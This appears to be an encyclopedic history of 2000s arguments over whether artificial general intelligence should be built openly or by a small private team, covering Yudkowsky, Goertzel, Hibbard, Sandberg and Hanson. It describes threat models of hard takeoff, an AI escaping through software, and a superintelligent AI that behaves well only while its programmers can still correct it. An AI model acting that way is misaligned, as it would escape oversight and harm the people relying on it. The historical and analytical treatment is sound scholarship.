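# Open-source versus closed development of artificial general intelligence in the safety debates of the 2000s

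## What the two sides disagreed about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason across at least as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In the 2000s, when most AI researchers worked on narrower problems, a small group of researchers and futurists argued over who should build AGI and how much of the work its builders should make public. Some wanted a public project like Linux, the operating system whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Others preferred a small private team chosen for its care about safety.

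The debate was more than a decade old when Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, asked whether AGI should be built in a top-secret installation by a select group of brilliant and morally upright people, or in an open project. They called these the "closed approach" and the "open approach", and asked whether there was any meaningful middle ground. Both men worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and they leaned toward openness on what they admitted were qualitative grounds.

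### Who argued, and where

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he posted the first full version of *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000. By "Singularity" he meant the use of technology to create an intelligence greater than human intelligence. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The nonprofit's early tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

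Ben Goertzel led Novamente, a company that wrote AGI software, and founded the AGI conference series. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had a background in scientific visualization and had released the 3-D graphics system Vis5D as open source in 1989. He wanted democratic governments to regulate AI. The two sides overlapped, since Yudkowsky at first advocated open-source AI and Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

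Most of the early argument took place on mailing lists. The Extropians list brought together people who hoped technology would transform human life. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Another list was devoted to AGI. Many people read more than one list. In April 2001, for instance, a contributor posting as Arctic Fox referred Extropians readers to SL4's recent discussions of an open-source AI.

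More formal venues followed. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that about 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. The group began an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, in February 2009. But scholars still wrote little about openness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2017 that he knew of no academic work directly on the subject, although Goertzel and Pitt had given it a section of a journal article in 2012. The record of the 2000s therefore consists largely of emails, often written quickly in reply to someone else's framing, so a single message is weak evidence of anyone's settled view.

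### The vocabulary

The term "AGI" has two origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes. It spread by another route, which began in 2001 or 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls emailing friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

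The word "general" distinguishes AGI from programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played at world-champion level but could do nothing else. An AGI that had never seen a chessboard could learn chess and then bookkeeping. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that such a system needs only the potential to solve every problem "given proper experience", not the ability to do so already. Researchers still disagree about the exact threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The people in this dispute had in mind machines at roughly that level or, more often, far beyond it.

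*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. The capital letter distinguishes this property from a pleasant manner, which a program can have without being Friendly. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, worried about a corporation building a powerful AI to pursue its own profits. Such an AI might do exactly what its owners intended, but it would not be Friendly, because it would serve those owners and not people at large. An AI whose well-meaning programmers wrote down the wrong goals would not be Friendly either. Goertzel and Pitt noted in 2012 that nobody had defined the concept more exactly than this.

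A "seed AI" starts below human level and can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) named Eurisko as the best existing example. Douglas Lenat's program had produced original results in fields from game-playing to chip design. In February 2002 Yudkowsky described the idea as the sum of general AI, self-improving AI and Friendly AI, and guessed that the first would take 80% of the effort and the other two 10% each. The mathematician I. J. Good had already proposed in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would soon far surpass human intelligence.

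In a "hard takeoff", which participants also called "FOOM", an AI rises from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for people to respond. Goertzel and Pitt mention visions of this happening in "days or even minutes". A laboratory might leave a promising program running on Friday and find on Monday that it could no longer switch it off. The LessWrong entry *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, which would give a parliament time to hold hearings. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the likelihood of a hard takeoff at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

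"Open source" describes software whose source code, the text that programmers write, is free for anyone to use and change. Users and developers in many places typically improve it by submitting changes to a public forum. A user who finds a fault in Apache, an open-source web server, can read the code, write a repair and share it with everybody, while a user of a closed product can only report the fault and wait for the developer to fix it.

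The programmer Eric Raymond coined the open-source movement's best-known maxim, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. A crash that baffles a program's author may be obvious to the one reader in a thousand who knows the device that triggers it. Raymond was writing about ordinary software, and advocates of open AGI extended his maxim to mistakes in a machine's goals. Those mistakes may be harder to notice, because a program with the wrong goal may not crash.

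### What a project can disclose

Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness is "not a binary variable", and he listed source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as things a developer might or might not share. Five kinds of disclosure matter most for the arguments of the 2000s.

If a project reveals that it exists, rivals learn that they have a competitor and governments learn that they have something to regulate. If it also publishes its theory, critics can look for conceptual flaws, though a capable rival may build on the ideas. Releasing the source code goes much further, because a stranger can then run, copy and alter the system without repeating the years of work behind it. Test results show outsiders how far a project has got, but not how to do the same. Bostrom thought that publishing such results would help a government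 see when and where to step in, whereas public code might make it harder for a government to take over the work by spreading it across many places.

Openness about safety methods is the least contentious kind. Bostrom judged it "unambiguously good", provided it did not give away too much else. The condition matters because it may be hard to explain a method for controlling a particular design without describing the design.

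Goertzel and Pitt describe two extremes, a top-secret installation that hides everything and a Linux-style project that hides almost nothing. Real proposals mixed openness and secrecy. In January 2000, Yudkowsky planned to make the code for the AI's core public, but he hoped for little public attention, with "no interference from politicians" and no faddish television programs about the Singularity. After he founded the Institute, he planned to keep the AI's code within a private research team, but he announced this in a note at the top of the plan's public web page.

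The Singularity Institute shared its work openly in its early years, so "secretive" describes it poorly. In April 2001 Yudkowsky circulated an "open commentary" version of *Creating Friendly AI* and invited readers to respond. That June the Institute published guidelines on Friendly AI, one day before version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. A draft of his theory of general intelligence followed in 2002, and a paper on what goals an AI should have followed in 2004. His later chapter on AI as a global risk carried a Creative Commons licence that let anyone copy it unaltered.

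Because the Institute had published its safety theory, Hibbard could cite its documents by section number when he attacked the theory on 9 May 2003. He complained that particular recommendations left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined. Yudkowsky replied to both the SL4 and AGI lists within about a day and conceded that the theory was incomplete. Advocates of openness say publication is for this kind of exchange, in which an outsider finds a gap and the author acknowledges it in public. *Creating Friendly AI* let readers judge what the Institute hoped to build, but they would have had no way to check whether a program later written in private matched the description.

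### Faster, sounder, or safer from abuse

The two sides disagreed about whether open or closed development would produce AGI sooner, how each would affect the chance that a well-intentioned team would make a fatal design mistake, and which would better stop people from misusing AGI or taking control of others with it.

Yudkowsky's first public reasons for giving up on open source were all about speed and practicality, not danger. In July 2001 a reader of the Extropians list asked why the Institute did not recruit volunteer programmers, and whether open work would do any damage. Yudkowsky replied that the Institute might open-source some of its tools but not the AI itself. Open source works best, he wrote, when people already understand what they are building, when a running program exists to attract them, and when a loosely coordinated team will do. He thought that an AI in its early stages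 met none of these conditions. Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, had argued the opposite that April, also on practical grounds. He said that publishing enough detail for a stranger to build the system was a prerequisite for building it at all.

By 2003, Yudkowsky was mainly concerned about error. "There are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose," he told Hibbard; the problem was people doing it by accident. Hibbard put more weight on power, warning in his 2008 paper *Open Source AI* that AI might enable a small group to take dictatorial control over everyone else. Public code denies insiders a monopoly, but it also gives malicious outsiders something to copy.

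Participants sometimes mixed these questions together. In one short section, Goertzel and Pitt discussed distrust of self-appointed elites, terrorists who might copy the code, finding bugs, and insiders who might defect. Hibbard discussed corruption, design errors and politics under separate headings. Bostrom later made the clearest distinction, calling the design question the "control problem" and the power question the "political problem". He treated speed as relevant to both.

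These questions need separating because a good answer to one may be useless for another. In February 2002 Robert Bradbury urged the Extropians list to choose open-source software, since an amoral AI might escape and spread through closed programs. Yudkowsky answered that open-source security was excellent against other humans but might make little difference to an AI. It is also unclear whether faster development is good or bad. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010 because he feared that a war fought with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would otherwise destroy humanity first. Bostrom observed that faster progress could leave less time to solve the control problem.

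How much weight each question deserved depended largely on what one believed about takeoff. If a single system could surpass all others in a few days, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether its design was sound, and politics would have little time to affect it. If many groups improved their systems gradually and at about the same rate, the ownership and regulation of those systems would matter far more. Goertzel suggested during the 2003 exchange that differing expectations about speed were a key point in the dispute. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard is consistent with this. He said he was concerned with AIs capable of a hard takeoff, and that if the systems in question were incapable of one, and officials could understand the choices built into them, he might dismiss the whole matter as "ordinary politics".

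## 1999 to 2002: the Singularity Institute plans an open-source AI and changes its mind

When Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, he thought a mind was too complex for any one project to build on a realistic budget. A team that tried would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and crude versions of the tools it needed. He therefore proposed to spread the work, as the creators of the Web had done. A small group would design the core, which would itself be open source, and thousands of programmers and companies would supply the rest.

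### An open core with an industry around it

The core, which he called Aicore, was to be a general framework for reasoning. Programmers would plug in "domdules" (domain modules), each covering one subject. A domdule for a company's cash flow would need data structures for payments and accounts, routines to detect simple facts about them, such as a bill still unpaid after sixty days, links from those facts to the program's goals, and some ability to plan how to meet a goal. Aicore would supply the general skills. If it had already learned to look for anomalies in another subject, it should soon be able to do the same with cash flow.

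The plan also called for a new programming language, Flare. Flare programs and data would both be XML, a text format that labels every item with tags, so that a programmer could attach extra information to an item without disturbing the rest. In *Flare vs LISP*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the example of one software package adding its own data to another package's object, with the language keeping the two from getting confused. He hoped that an AI would one day inspect and alter its own code in the same way.

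The first commercial product would be an AI that helped people find bugs. Yudkowsky reasoned that humans have a visual cortex but no equivalent for source code, so a programmer is like a blind painter, and even a limited AI that specialised in code would be a great help. He put information technology at half of US capital spending, which gave companies a reason to adopt the tool and improve it. Their copies would exchange useful tricks through a shared "Planetary AI Pool". After some years the AI would understand programs well enough to rewrite its own code, and a last project, Elisson, would turn it into a seed AI. This last stage might not be open, because he thought Elisson could require a centralised effort, and he pictured the Institute quietly renting a supercomputer to run it.

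He admitted that his development times were wild guesses. A first version of Flare might take six months to a year, and an Aicore that did something impressive might take two to three years. He did not expect many users within four years, which left six years for everything else if the seed AI was to arrive by 2010.

### Why the code should be public

Yudkowsky took much of his case from Raymond's essays on open source. Volunteers would contribute ideas, including better designs, and labour, especially for testing and debugging. He argued that a good enough idea in an open project attracts the programmers to carry it out, while in a closed project each bright idea means more work for the same few people. He rejected venture capital because he thought investors would probably insist on a proprietary architecture, and he reckoned that ten full-time developers would achieve less than one with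 a thousand volunteers.

Yudkowsky also saw public code as a way to protect the Institute's engineers from its directors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run when the board, made up of donors who never quite believed in it, loses its nerve and demands unworkable rules. If the code was public, the engineers could reply, "We'll pack up our code and leave." For the same reason, he wanted the Institute to publish its accounts, down to staff salaries. This safeguard was much narrower than the one Hibbard later sought, because it gave the public no say. Yudkowsky thought the AI's goals were an engineering question, and he did not want a board, a government or even a worldwide vote to settle it.

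He wanted AI developed quickly because he feared nanotechnology would arrive first. Without intervention, he guessed, advanced nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, while AI would arrive in about 2020. He thought AI could be developed the necessary ten years sooner, because software is easier to speed up with money and effort than, for example, the technology for copying a human mind into a computer, which he expected in 2040. He also expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to war, so he did not think humanity could "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity it got. In 2000, his concern for human survival was therefore a reason for openness, because the worst danger he could see was being late and public development was the fastest method he knew.

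### The dangers he had in mind

In the chapter on development strategy, Yudkowsky worried that developers might split Flare or Aicore into incompatible versions or quarrel over how minds work, and that large vendors might add proprietary extensions and capture the market. He thought the worst threat was that someone might patent an algorithm essential to any mind, and that nanotechnology would arrive before the patent expired. As a defence, he proposed a licence called "patentleft", which would require anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions. He did not discuss in that chapter what would happen if a stranger copied Aicore and made something dangerous.

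Elsewhere in the plan, Yudkowsky wrote in a parenthesis that he was holding back some details of Flare in case somebody released a poor imitation first. He had no such fear about AI, because he thought anyone bright enough to implement any part of Aicore without his help would also be bright enough to "do their own navigation", meaning to judge which future to steer towards. That is a large assumption, since someone with the skill to build a powerful system may lack the foresight to build it safely. By 2003 he was arguing that most of the danger came from this gap between skill and foresight.

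Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that a late version of Aicore, shared among many users and able to improve itself, would take off before anyone meant it to. He wanted that version to have almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI, and the plan was to put them in the public code so that everyone would have them. He held back only a list of hazards, not a program. He suspected that AI built into all the world's software might prove nearly as bad as nanotechnology, and he declined to list the ways it could go wrong, "especially in public fora".

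He also meant the project to survive a hostile government. If legislators made open development of AI too difficult, the project could move to Australia or China. If they banned AI altogether, contributors could go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. These measures would also have made the project very hard to stop for people who had good reason to stop it.

### The note about a private team

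Sometime between the Institute's founding in July 2000 and 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky added the note in which he declared much of this obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. He attributed most of these changes to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem proved harder than expected, the old strategy would remain "a valid fallback plan".

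The reversal follows from the plan's reasoning. Yudkowsky had wanted thousands of contributors because he thought no single team could afford to build a mind. If one team could, most of the case for openness disappeared. The note does not mention misuse or accidents, and Yudkowsky would hardly have kept an open-source project as a fallback if he had regarded public AI code as a threat to humanity.

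By September 2000, however, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt other builders. He told the Extropians list that he trusted the intentions of scientists and engineers, but that good intentions also required competence, and he was "not screamingly enthusiastic" about relying on the competence of whoever built the first AI. He thought coercion would only make matters worse, so he saw two things he could do: write up what he knew about Friendly AI, which was a form of openness, and try to be first. His later safety argument for closed work started from the same doubt about competence, but he did not apply it to source code in this message.

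### Tymes and the one-man project

The new policy frustrated volunteers. In April 2001 a reader forwarded a *Wired* profile of Yudkowsky, McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), to the Extropians list, and members argued over how little the Institute had to show. Eugene Leitl told Yudkowsky that nothing convinces better than "a killer demo". Adrian Tymes agreed and complained that he had offered long before to help implement Flare, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the notes.

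Yudkowsky replied that he was the Institute's only full-time worker and was busy with Friendly AI. Goertzel had been developing an AI system called Webmind, and Yudkowsky had recently put aside his other work to write him a paper on how to make it Friendly. Webmind collapsed soon afterward. Yudkowsky said work on Flare could not start until somebody was available to run it full time. Tymes answered that he had been volunteering for that job but could not do it without the specifications.

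Tymes favoured publication for two reasons. He told Yudkowsky that a complex project that depends on one person takes practically for ever, whereas outsiders with detailed notes can finish the work. He also thought that writing for strangers corrects a kind of self-deception, because an author who keeps a design in his head can believe it is in better order than it is. He thought even incomplete notes were worth posting, because they would show everyone what was missing. His example was a plasma engine calculator he had once posted to the list. He saw the flaws in his calculations only after posting it, and as far as he knew no other reader ever found them, so the example supports his point about self-deception better than it supports Linus's law.

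Others worried that the project would lose contributors. Samantha Atkins said Yudkowsky's decision not to open-source at least parts of it "hurts a lot", and that some of the people who most wanted to help would write no significant code without an assurance that it would be open. Brian Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, replied while Yudkowsky was away at a conference. He wrote that Flare would be nice to have but was not essential, and that the Institute expected to begin coding its AI late that year in Python, an existing language. Volunteers were not urgently needed under the new plan.

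Mitchell Porter suggested that anyone impatient for orders should try to write some part of a seed AI alone, starting from what Yudkowsky had already published. He thought that the more people did this, the better. Tymes called it a nice idea and objected only that it seemed to depend on Flare, for which no specifications existed. He raised no concern about amateurs working separately on a self-improving AI.

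### Three engineering reasons, and the replies to them

Yudkowsky gave his practical reasons against open source on 12 July 2001, in an exchange with a reader posting as "Reason". The reader had asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source software and had many users interested in AI, and whether ten or twenty part-time programmers could damage the Institute's mission. The reader then answered each of Yudkowsky's three points.

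The first was that open source suits a product people already understand, such as Linux, which followed earlier versions of the Unix operating system. Reason told Yudkowsky that a mostly finished top-level design would provide enough understanding. The leaders could then keep dividing the work until each piece was small enough to code. He added that any software project without such a plan, open or closed, was pretty much doomed.

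Yudkowsky also argued that an AI might need an enormous amount of code before it could do anything to attract volunteers. Reason thought a half-finished tool or a demonstration would attract them, since programmers like to fill in a framework and a partial one with clear guidelines would "beg to have components coded" for it.

The last argument was that the early stages would need a very tightly knit team. Reason accepted this for the initial design. In his experience, though, at least 80% of programming time goes into completing things somebody has already specified and prototyped, and he asked why an AI should be different. He proposed that the Institute's core team turn its theory into a framework with defined connections between components, publish it, and see who turned up to build the components. He admitted that he knew comparatively little about the field.

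Yudkowsky answered later the same day that coding a living mind was likely to be "just a little bit more complicated than that". He said that even in a closed-source project, the Institute could give a part-time volunteer any part of the AI that could be cleanly separated from the rest, but he doubted that much could be. He thought everybody on the team would need deep understanding and continuous creativity, and he expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

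The two men disagreed most over whether a mind can be divided into components. Reason's published framework was close to what Yudkowsky had proposed eighteen months earlier, when he wrote that the open-source strategy was possible only because a mind divides into an architecture and its domdules. If Yudkowsky still believed that, his answer to Reason was weak. If he had come to think that the parts of a mind depend on one another too closely for outsiders to work on them separately, the third reason was strong, and it fits his remark that the problem would expand. But he did not explain what had changed his view of the design.

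It is also unclear how far these reasons explain his change of mind. He told Reason that he gave up on open source after reading Raymond, yet he had relied on Raymond's essays throughout the original plan. He had even acknowledged in that plan that volunteers need something they can run, and that an AI would take a lot of work before anyone could run it. In 2000 he proposed to solve this by starting with Flare, which was easier to build and explain, and by paying a core staff. The lower estimate of resources in his note is therefore the better explanation for the reversal, and the three reasons are supporting arguments. He did not answer the question about damage to the mission, except to say that the Institute might open-source some of its tools.

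### What became of the open part

Flare was one of those tools. Four days after the exchange, Yudkowsky posted quickly written notes for programmers in *PROJ: Flare* (2001) and asked for a volunteer to lead the project, for which the Institute had no funding. On 24 July, Yudkowsky's *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001) launched the project and named Dmitriy Myshkin as its leader. The Singularity Institute (2001) gave Flare a fully open-source licence, hoped to write the first line of code in late August, and expected to begin its AI before Flare was ready for serious use.

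Flare does not seem to have produced a usable language. This fits the second of Yudkowsky's reasons, since the project had no running program to attract anyone, but it is weak evidence because Flare also had no money, and some experienced programmers disliked its design. Samantha Atkins had told Yudkowsky in April that basing a language on XML made very little sense and that Lisp, an older language popular in AI research, could already do most of what he wanted.

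OpenCog offers a better test. It opened in 2008 with code that Goertzel's company had already written, so a small team had done the early work and volunteers had something to start from. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a project needs running code and a close team at the beginning, but Reason had recommended roughly the same sequence. Later AI software divides much as Yudkowsky suggested in July 2001, into open tools and closed systems. Siegel (2026), defending open source in *Fortune*, describes a shared base of software to which companies, universities and tens of thousands of volunteers contribute, and frontier models that are completely closed. Developers who do publish a model usually train it in-house and release the finished product. This pattern cannot show that Yudkowsky's reasons were right, because companies also keep models closed to make money from them. The teams behind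 the largest models also have hundreds of people, far more than the tightly knit group he had in mind.

### Open code against an AI

In February 2002 Bradbury warned that an amoral AI might escape through closed programs. His concern was the software on everybody's computers, not who should be able to read the AI's own code, and he urged readers to choose open-source programs even if they did less. Yudkowsky doubted that open-source security would make much difference to an AI and told him not to bother, "at least, not for that particular reason". He wrote that people should worry about defending themselves from one another, and about ordinary computer viruses that might begin to evolve.

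This remark sets a limit to Linus's law that was missing from the engineering arguments of 2001. Many readers make a program safer because they find its flaws before an attacker of similar ability does, but they may add very little protection against an attacker that can find flaws no human reader would notice. The remark was not an argument for building AI in private, because if open and closed programs are equally helpless against a superhuman attacker, the danger of an escaped AI gives no reason to prefer either.

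## 2003 to 2008: the case for a small private team

Hibbard attacked the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003, almost two years after they were made public. He first took up the politics of regulation. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI rules Congress tried to enforce would be "completely unworkable". He thought such rules were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. Hibbard replied that trusting individuals' good intentions had proved dangerous in the past.

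### Greed or accident

Hibbard expected the Singularity to overturn the existing balance of power. He expected wealthy and influential people and institutions to foresee this and try to benefit from it. He thought the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. In his view, corporations would teach their AIs to value profit, and governments would teach theirs to value political and military power. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate AI through an agency that would monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution.

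Hibbard did not think a well-meaning inventor could keep AI from the powerful. He expected researchers to put their breakthroughs in the public domain, make them while working for a wealthy employer, or sell them to one. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He therefore counted publication among the ways that ideas reach the powerful. In 2003 he was calling for public control of AI, and he did not add open code to his case until his 2008 paper.

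Hibbard worried about the vagueness of the guidelines for the same reason. *Creating Friendly AI* proposed that an AI would work out what Friendliness meant by studying most of humanity in great depth, which only a superintelligence could do. Until then, its programmers would decide what it should value. Hibbard pointed out that this would let a wealthy organisation choose values that suited itself.

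Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". He thought people in the future would find his era's morality as barbaric as his contemporaries found the morality of 1900, so nobody should permanently fix their own values in a machine. An AI needed to be able to improve morally, as people do, and it should represent the whole species. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it fair ones. A corporation that tried to build an AI devoted to profit would not take over the world and might well destroy it, because the AI would not do what its owners thought they had told it to do.

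He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. With enough computing power, people who did not understand intelligence might "brute-force" it by trying one design after another until something worked. He said friendliness could not be brute-forced. He gave no reason in the email, but his later writing suggests one. Someone searching blindly can easily test whether a program solves problems, but has no comparable test for whether it will stay benevolent once it is more powerful than the people testing it.

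Yudkowsky also told Hibbard that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He meant this as an objection to regulation, but it also implies that publishing safety advice, as the Institute was then doing, was less useful. If he was right, *Creating Friendly AI* could help only the few readers willing to study it at length, and it would not restrain careless researchers.

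The Institute asked Hibbard for a concrete proposal, and he drafted an enforceable regulation. On the web page where he collected the exchange, he accused the Institute of contempt for democracy, which he traced to contempt for the general public. This reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that misery always results when movements that claim to act for humanity but despise ordinary people get power.

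### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's proposals rested on a different picture of AI. He listed six assumptions that Hibbard appeared to be making, and rejected them all:

1. AIs are very powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory and the same class of AI.
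3. There is no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. Everyone's systems improve a bit at a time and at roughly the same rate.
4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand.
5. Government workers can look at an AI's design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Some choices in the design make a difference to society that officials can understand, and the public's interests conflict with the developers' over those choices. This conflict matters more than the benefit of leaving the work to the most competent developers.

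The list is partly guesswork. Hibbard's agency would indeed need inspectors who could judge an AI. But he had written that the Singularity would "completely change power relations", which does not suggest a technology that arrives gradually. He had also complained that the Institute left its moral terms undefined, so he is unlikely to have thought it had found an easy solution.

The case for openness needs fewer of these assumptions than the case for regulation. It depends most on gradual progress, since outsiders who read the code need time to find a dangerous mistake and get it fixed. Openness could still help in a hard takeoff if readers found the mistake beforehand, but someone outside the project would have to be able to tell from a design whether it was safe. This person need not work for a government. The argument that open code stops insiders from seizing power requires a conflict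 of interest between developers and the public, but the argument about finding bugs works without one.

Advocates of openness don't need to think that machine morality is easy. If it were, they would have little reason to want thousands of people checking it. The assumption about computing resources even weakens their case, because if everyone has the same theory, the owner of the largest computer has the strongest AI, and publishing code would give rich organisations the theory for free.

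### Which beliefs favour secrecy

In August 2003 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, tried to work out when an AI developer should keep quiet. He was writing on the Extropians list, in a thread with the subject line "Is this safe/prudent?" He thought the answer depended on whether an AI can rapidly develop itself, whether a seed AI has a high "complexity threshold" that only a huge effort could overcome or is a matter of finding the right template, and whether people expect the effect on the world to be large or small.

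The answers produce eight scenarios. Sandberg set aside the four in which rapid self-development is impossible, although he considered refined versions of them real possibilities. In the other four, a small group could build a seed AI if the threshold is low. If it is high, amateurs are unlikely to succeed, and the winner will be a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Sandberg listed "a popular open source initiative" as one way to assemble an effort that size, along with the Singularity Institute and "selling out to North Korea".

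| What the developer believes | What Sandberg thought followed |
|---|---|
| The threshold is low, and AI development is too dangerous to allow | Persuade the public, and accept anti-terror raids on AI developers |
| The threshold is low, and the developer could do it right | Work in secret and hope to be first |
| The threshold is low, and AI will change the world only a little | Share source code to speed development |
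| The threshold is high, and the developer is likely to join a good central project or has a fair chance in a race | Go public |
| The threshold is high, and the developer distrusts the central project | Keep quiet |

According to Sandberg, developers who thought AI would almost certainly be safe might work in secret to be first, or share their code so that AI arrived sooner. If the threshold was high, he thought sharing code would make little difference, except that knowledgeable outsiders could criticise it. Such criticism was the main benefit that advocates claimed for openness, and he saw it arising in the situation where openness carried the least risk.

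He understood Yudkowsky to believe in a powerful seed AI whose threshold was "not too high". If policymakers came to share that belief, he expected them to treat AI research like homemade biological weapons, with "marines kicking in doors". He inferred that most people who believed in seed AI would stay quiet about it. The Institute instead announced publicly that it meant to build the world's first AGI. The announcement appeared in its May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, which Emerson (2004) sent to the SL4 list. The bulletin also appealed for programmers and included a friendly statement from Sandberg about the Institute's research.

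Sandberg treated the threshold as fixed, but Yudkowsky thought it fell as computers improved. This matters for publication because code released while the threshold is high remains available after it drops. A developer who expected hardware to keep improving could therefore have a reason to withhold code that nobody could yet use to do harm.

### The argument, step by step

The Institute seems never to have set out its full case in one place during these years. In October 2010 Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had to construct the argument himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably undergo a hard takeoff, and the result would probably have little regard for human values. He thought this made sense if one accepted the premises,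 which he did not. His version explains why careless work is dangerous, but it takes further steps to conclude that careful work should be private. Yudkowsky's writings from 2003 to 2008 support something like this:

1. An AI that can improve itself may become vastly superhuman very quickly, which would give the first such AI decisive power over the future.
2. Most designs that would produce a working AGI would be unsafe.
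3. Making a design safe takes extra time, so a careful team is at a disadvantage against an equally able careless one.
4. Published work on AI capabilities helps careless teams catch up.
5. A careful team should therefore keep its capabilities work private and try to finish first.

Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sudden rise at length in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press). He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They added material steadily, but the reaction kept dying away until each splitting atom caused, on average, more than one further split. After that, the reaction sustained itself.

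In the same way, he wrote, there is a huge difference between an AI in which each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one in which it leads to 1.0006. In the first, a single improvement produces a chain of about 1,700 on average and then stops, while in the second the chain can grow without limit. Slow and steady research could therefore end in a sudden leap. The analogy shows that such a leap is possible, but not that AI research has such a threshold or that anybody is near it.

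Yudkowsky called the consequence a "first-mover effect", meaning that the future would depend mainly on whichever mind crossed the threshold first. This favours a small team. If one careless project can cause a global catastrophe, persuading most developers to be careful is not enough. But if the first AI settles the outcome, a single group only has to succeed once, although it must do so on the first try. He added that raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than changing global politics.

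He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable outcome, but he was not very confident of it. If none occurred, he wanted to be able to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly. He wrote that if no single project could do global damage, researchers would learn from one another's successes, and a law might require them to report their Friendliness strategies publicly. His case for a private team therefore depended heavily on his forecast of sharp jumps, and he accepted a good deal of openness if that forecast was wrong.

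Robin Hanson attacked the forecast in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. In *Fund UberTool?*, he asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering a company that plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the main improvements to itself, and use them to make its own developers more productive. Hanson observed that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This is a strong reason to doubt any particular company's plan. It is a weaker reason to doubt Yudkowsky's claim, because the minds behind those earlier improvements stayed the same, whereas a seed AI would improve its own intelligence.

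Yudkowsky claimed that most designs are unsafe, and took his best-known example from Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed an AI that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would take that happiness as its goal. Yudkowsky argued that while the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by solving people's problems, as its programmers intended. Once it was superintelligent, it might cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. So the AI would appear to work well for as long as its programmers could still correct it.

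This is a serious difficulty for Linus's law, because running the program might not reveal the mistake until it is too late. But Yudkowsky found the mistake by reading Hibbard's published proposal. So the example weakens the case for relying on users to test an AI, but it also supports letting critics read about the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky was just as harsh about Goertzel's AGI project, writing in January 2005 that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." He added that if he did not believe this, he would be working for Goertzel that instant, which suggests that he objected to the design and not to Goertzel's motives. Novamente was a private company whose code was not yet open, so he did not think privacy made a project safe, and his argument favoured only one kind of private team. Two years later the Institute made Goertzel its director of research.

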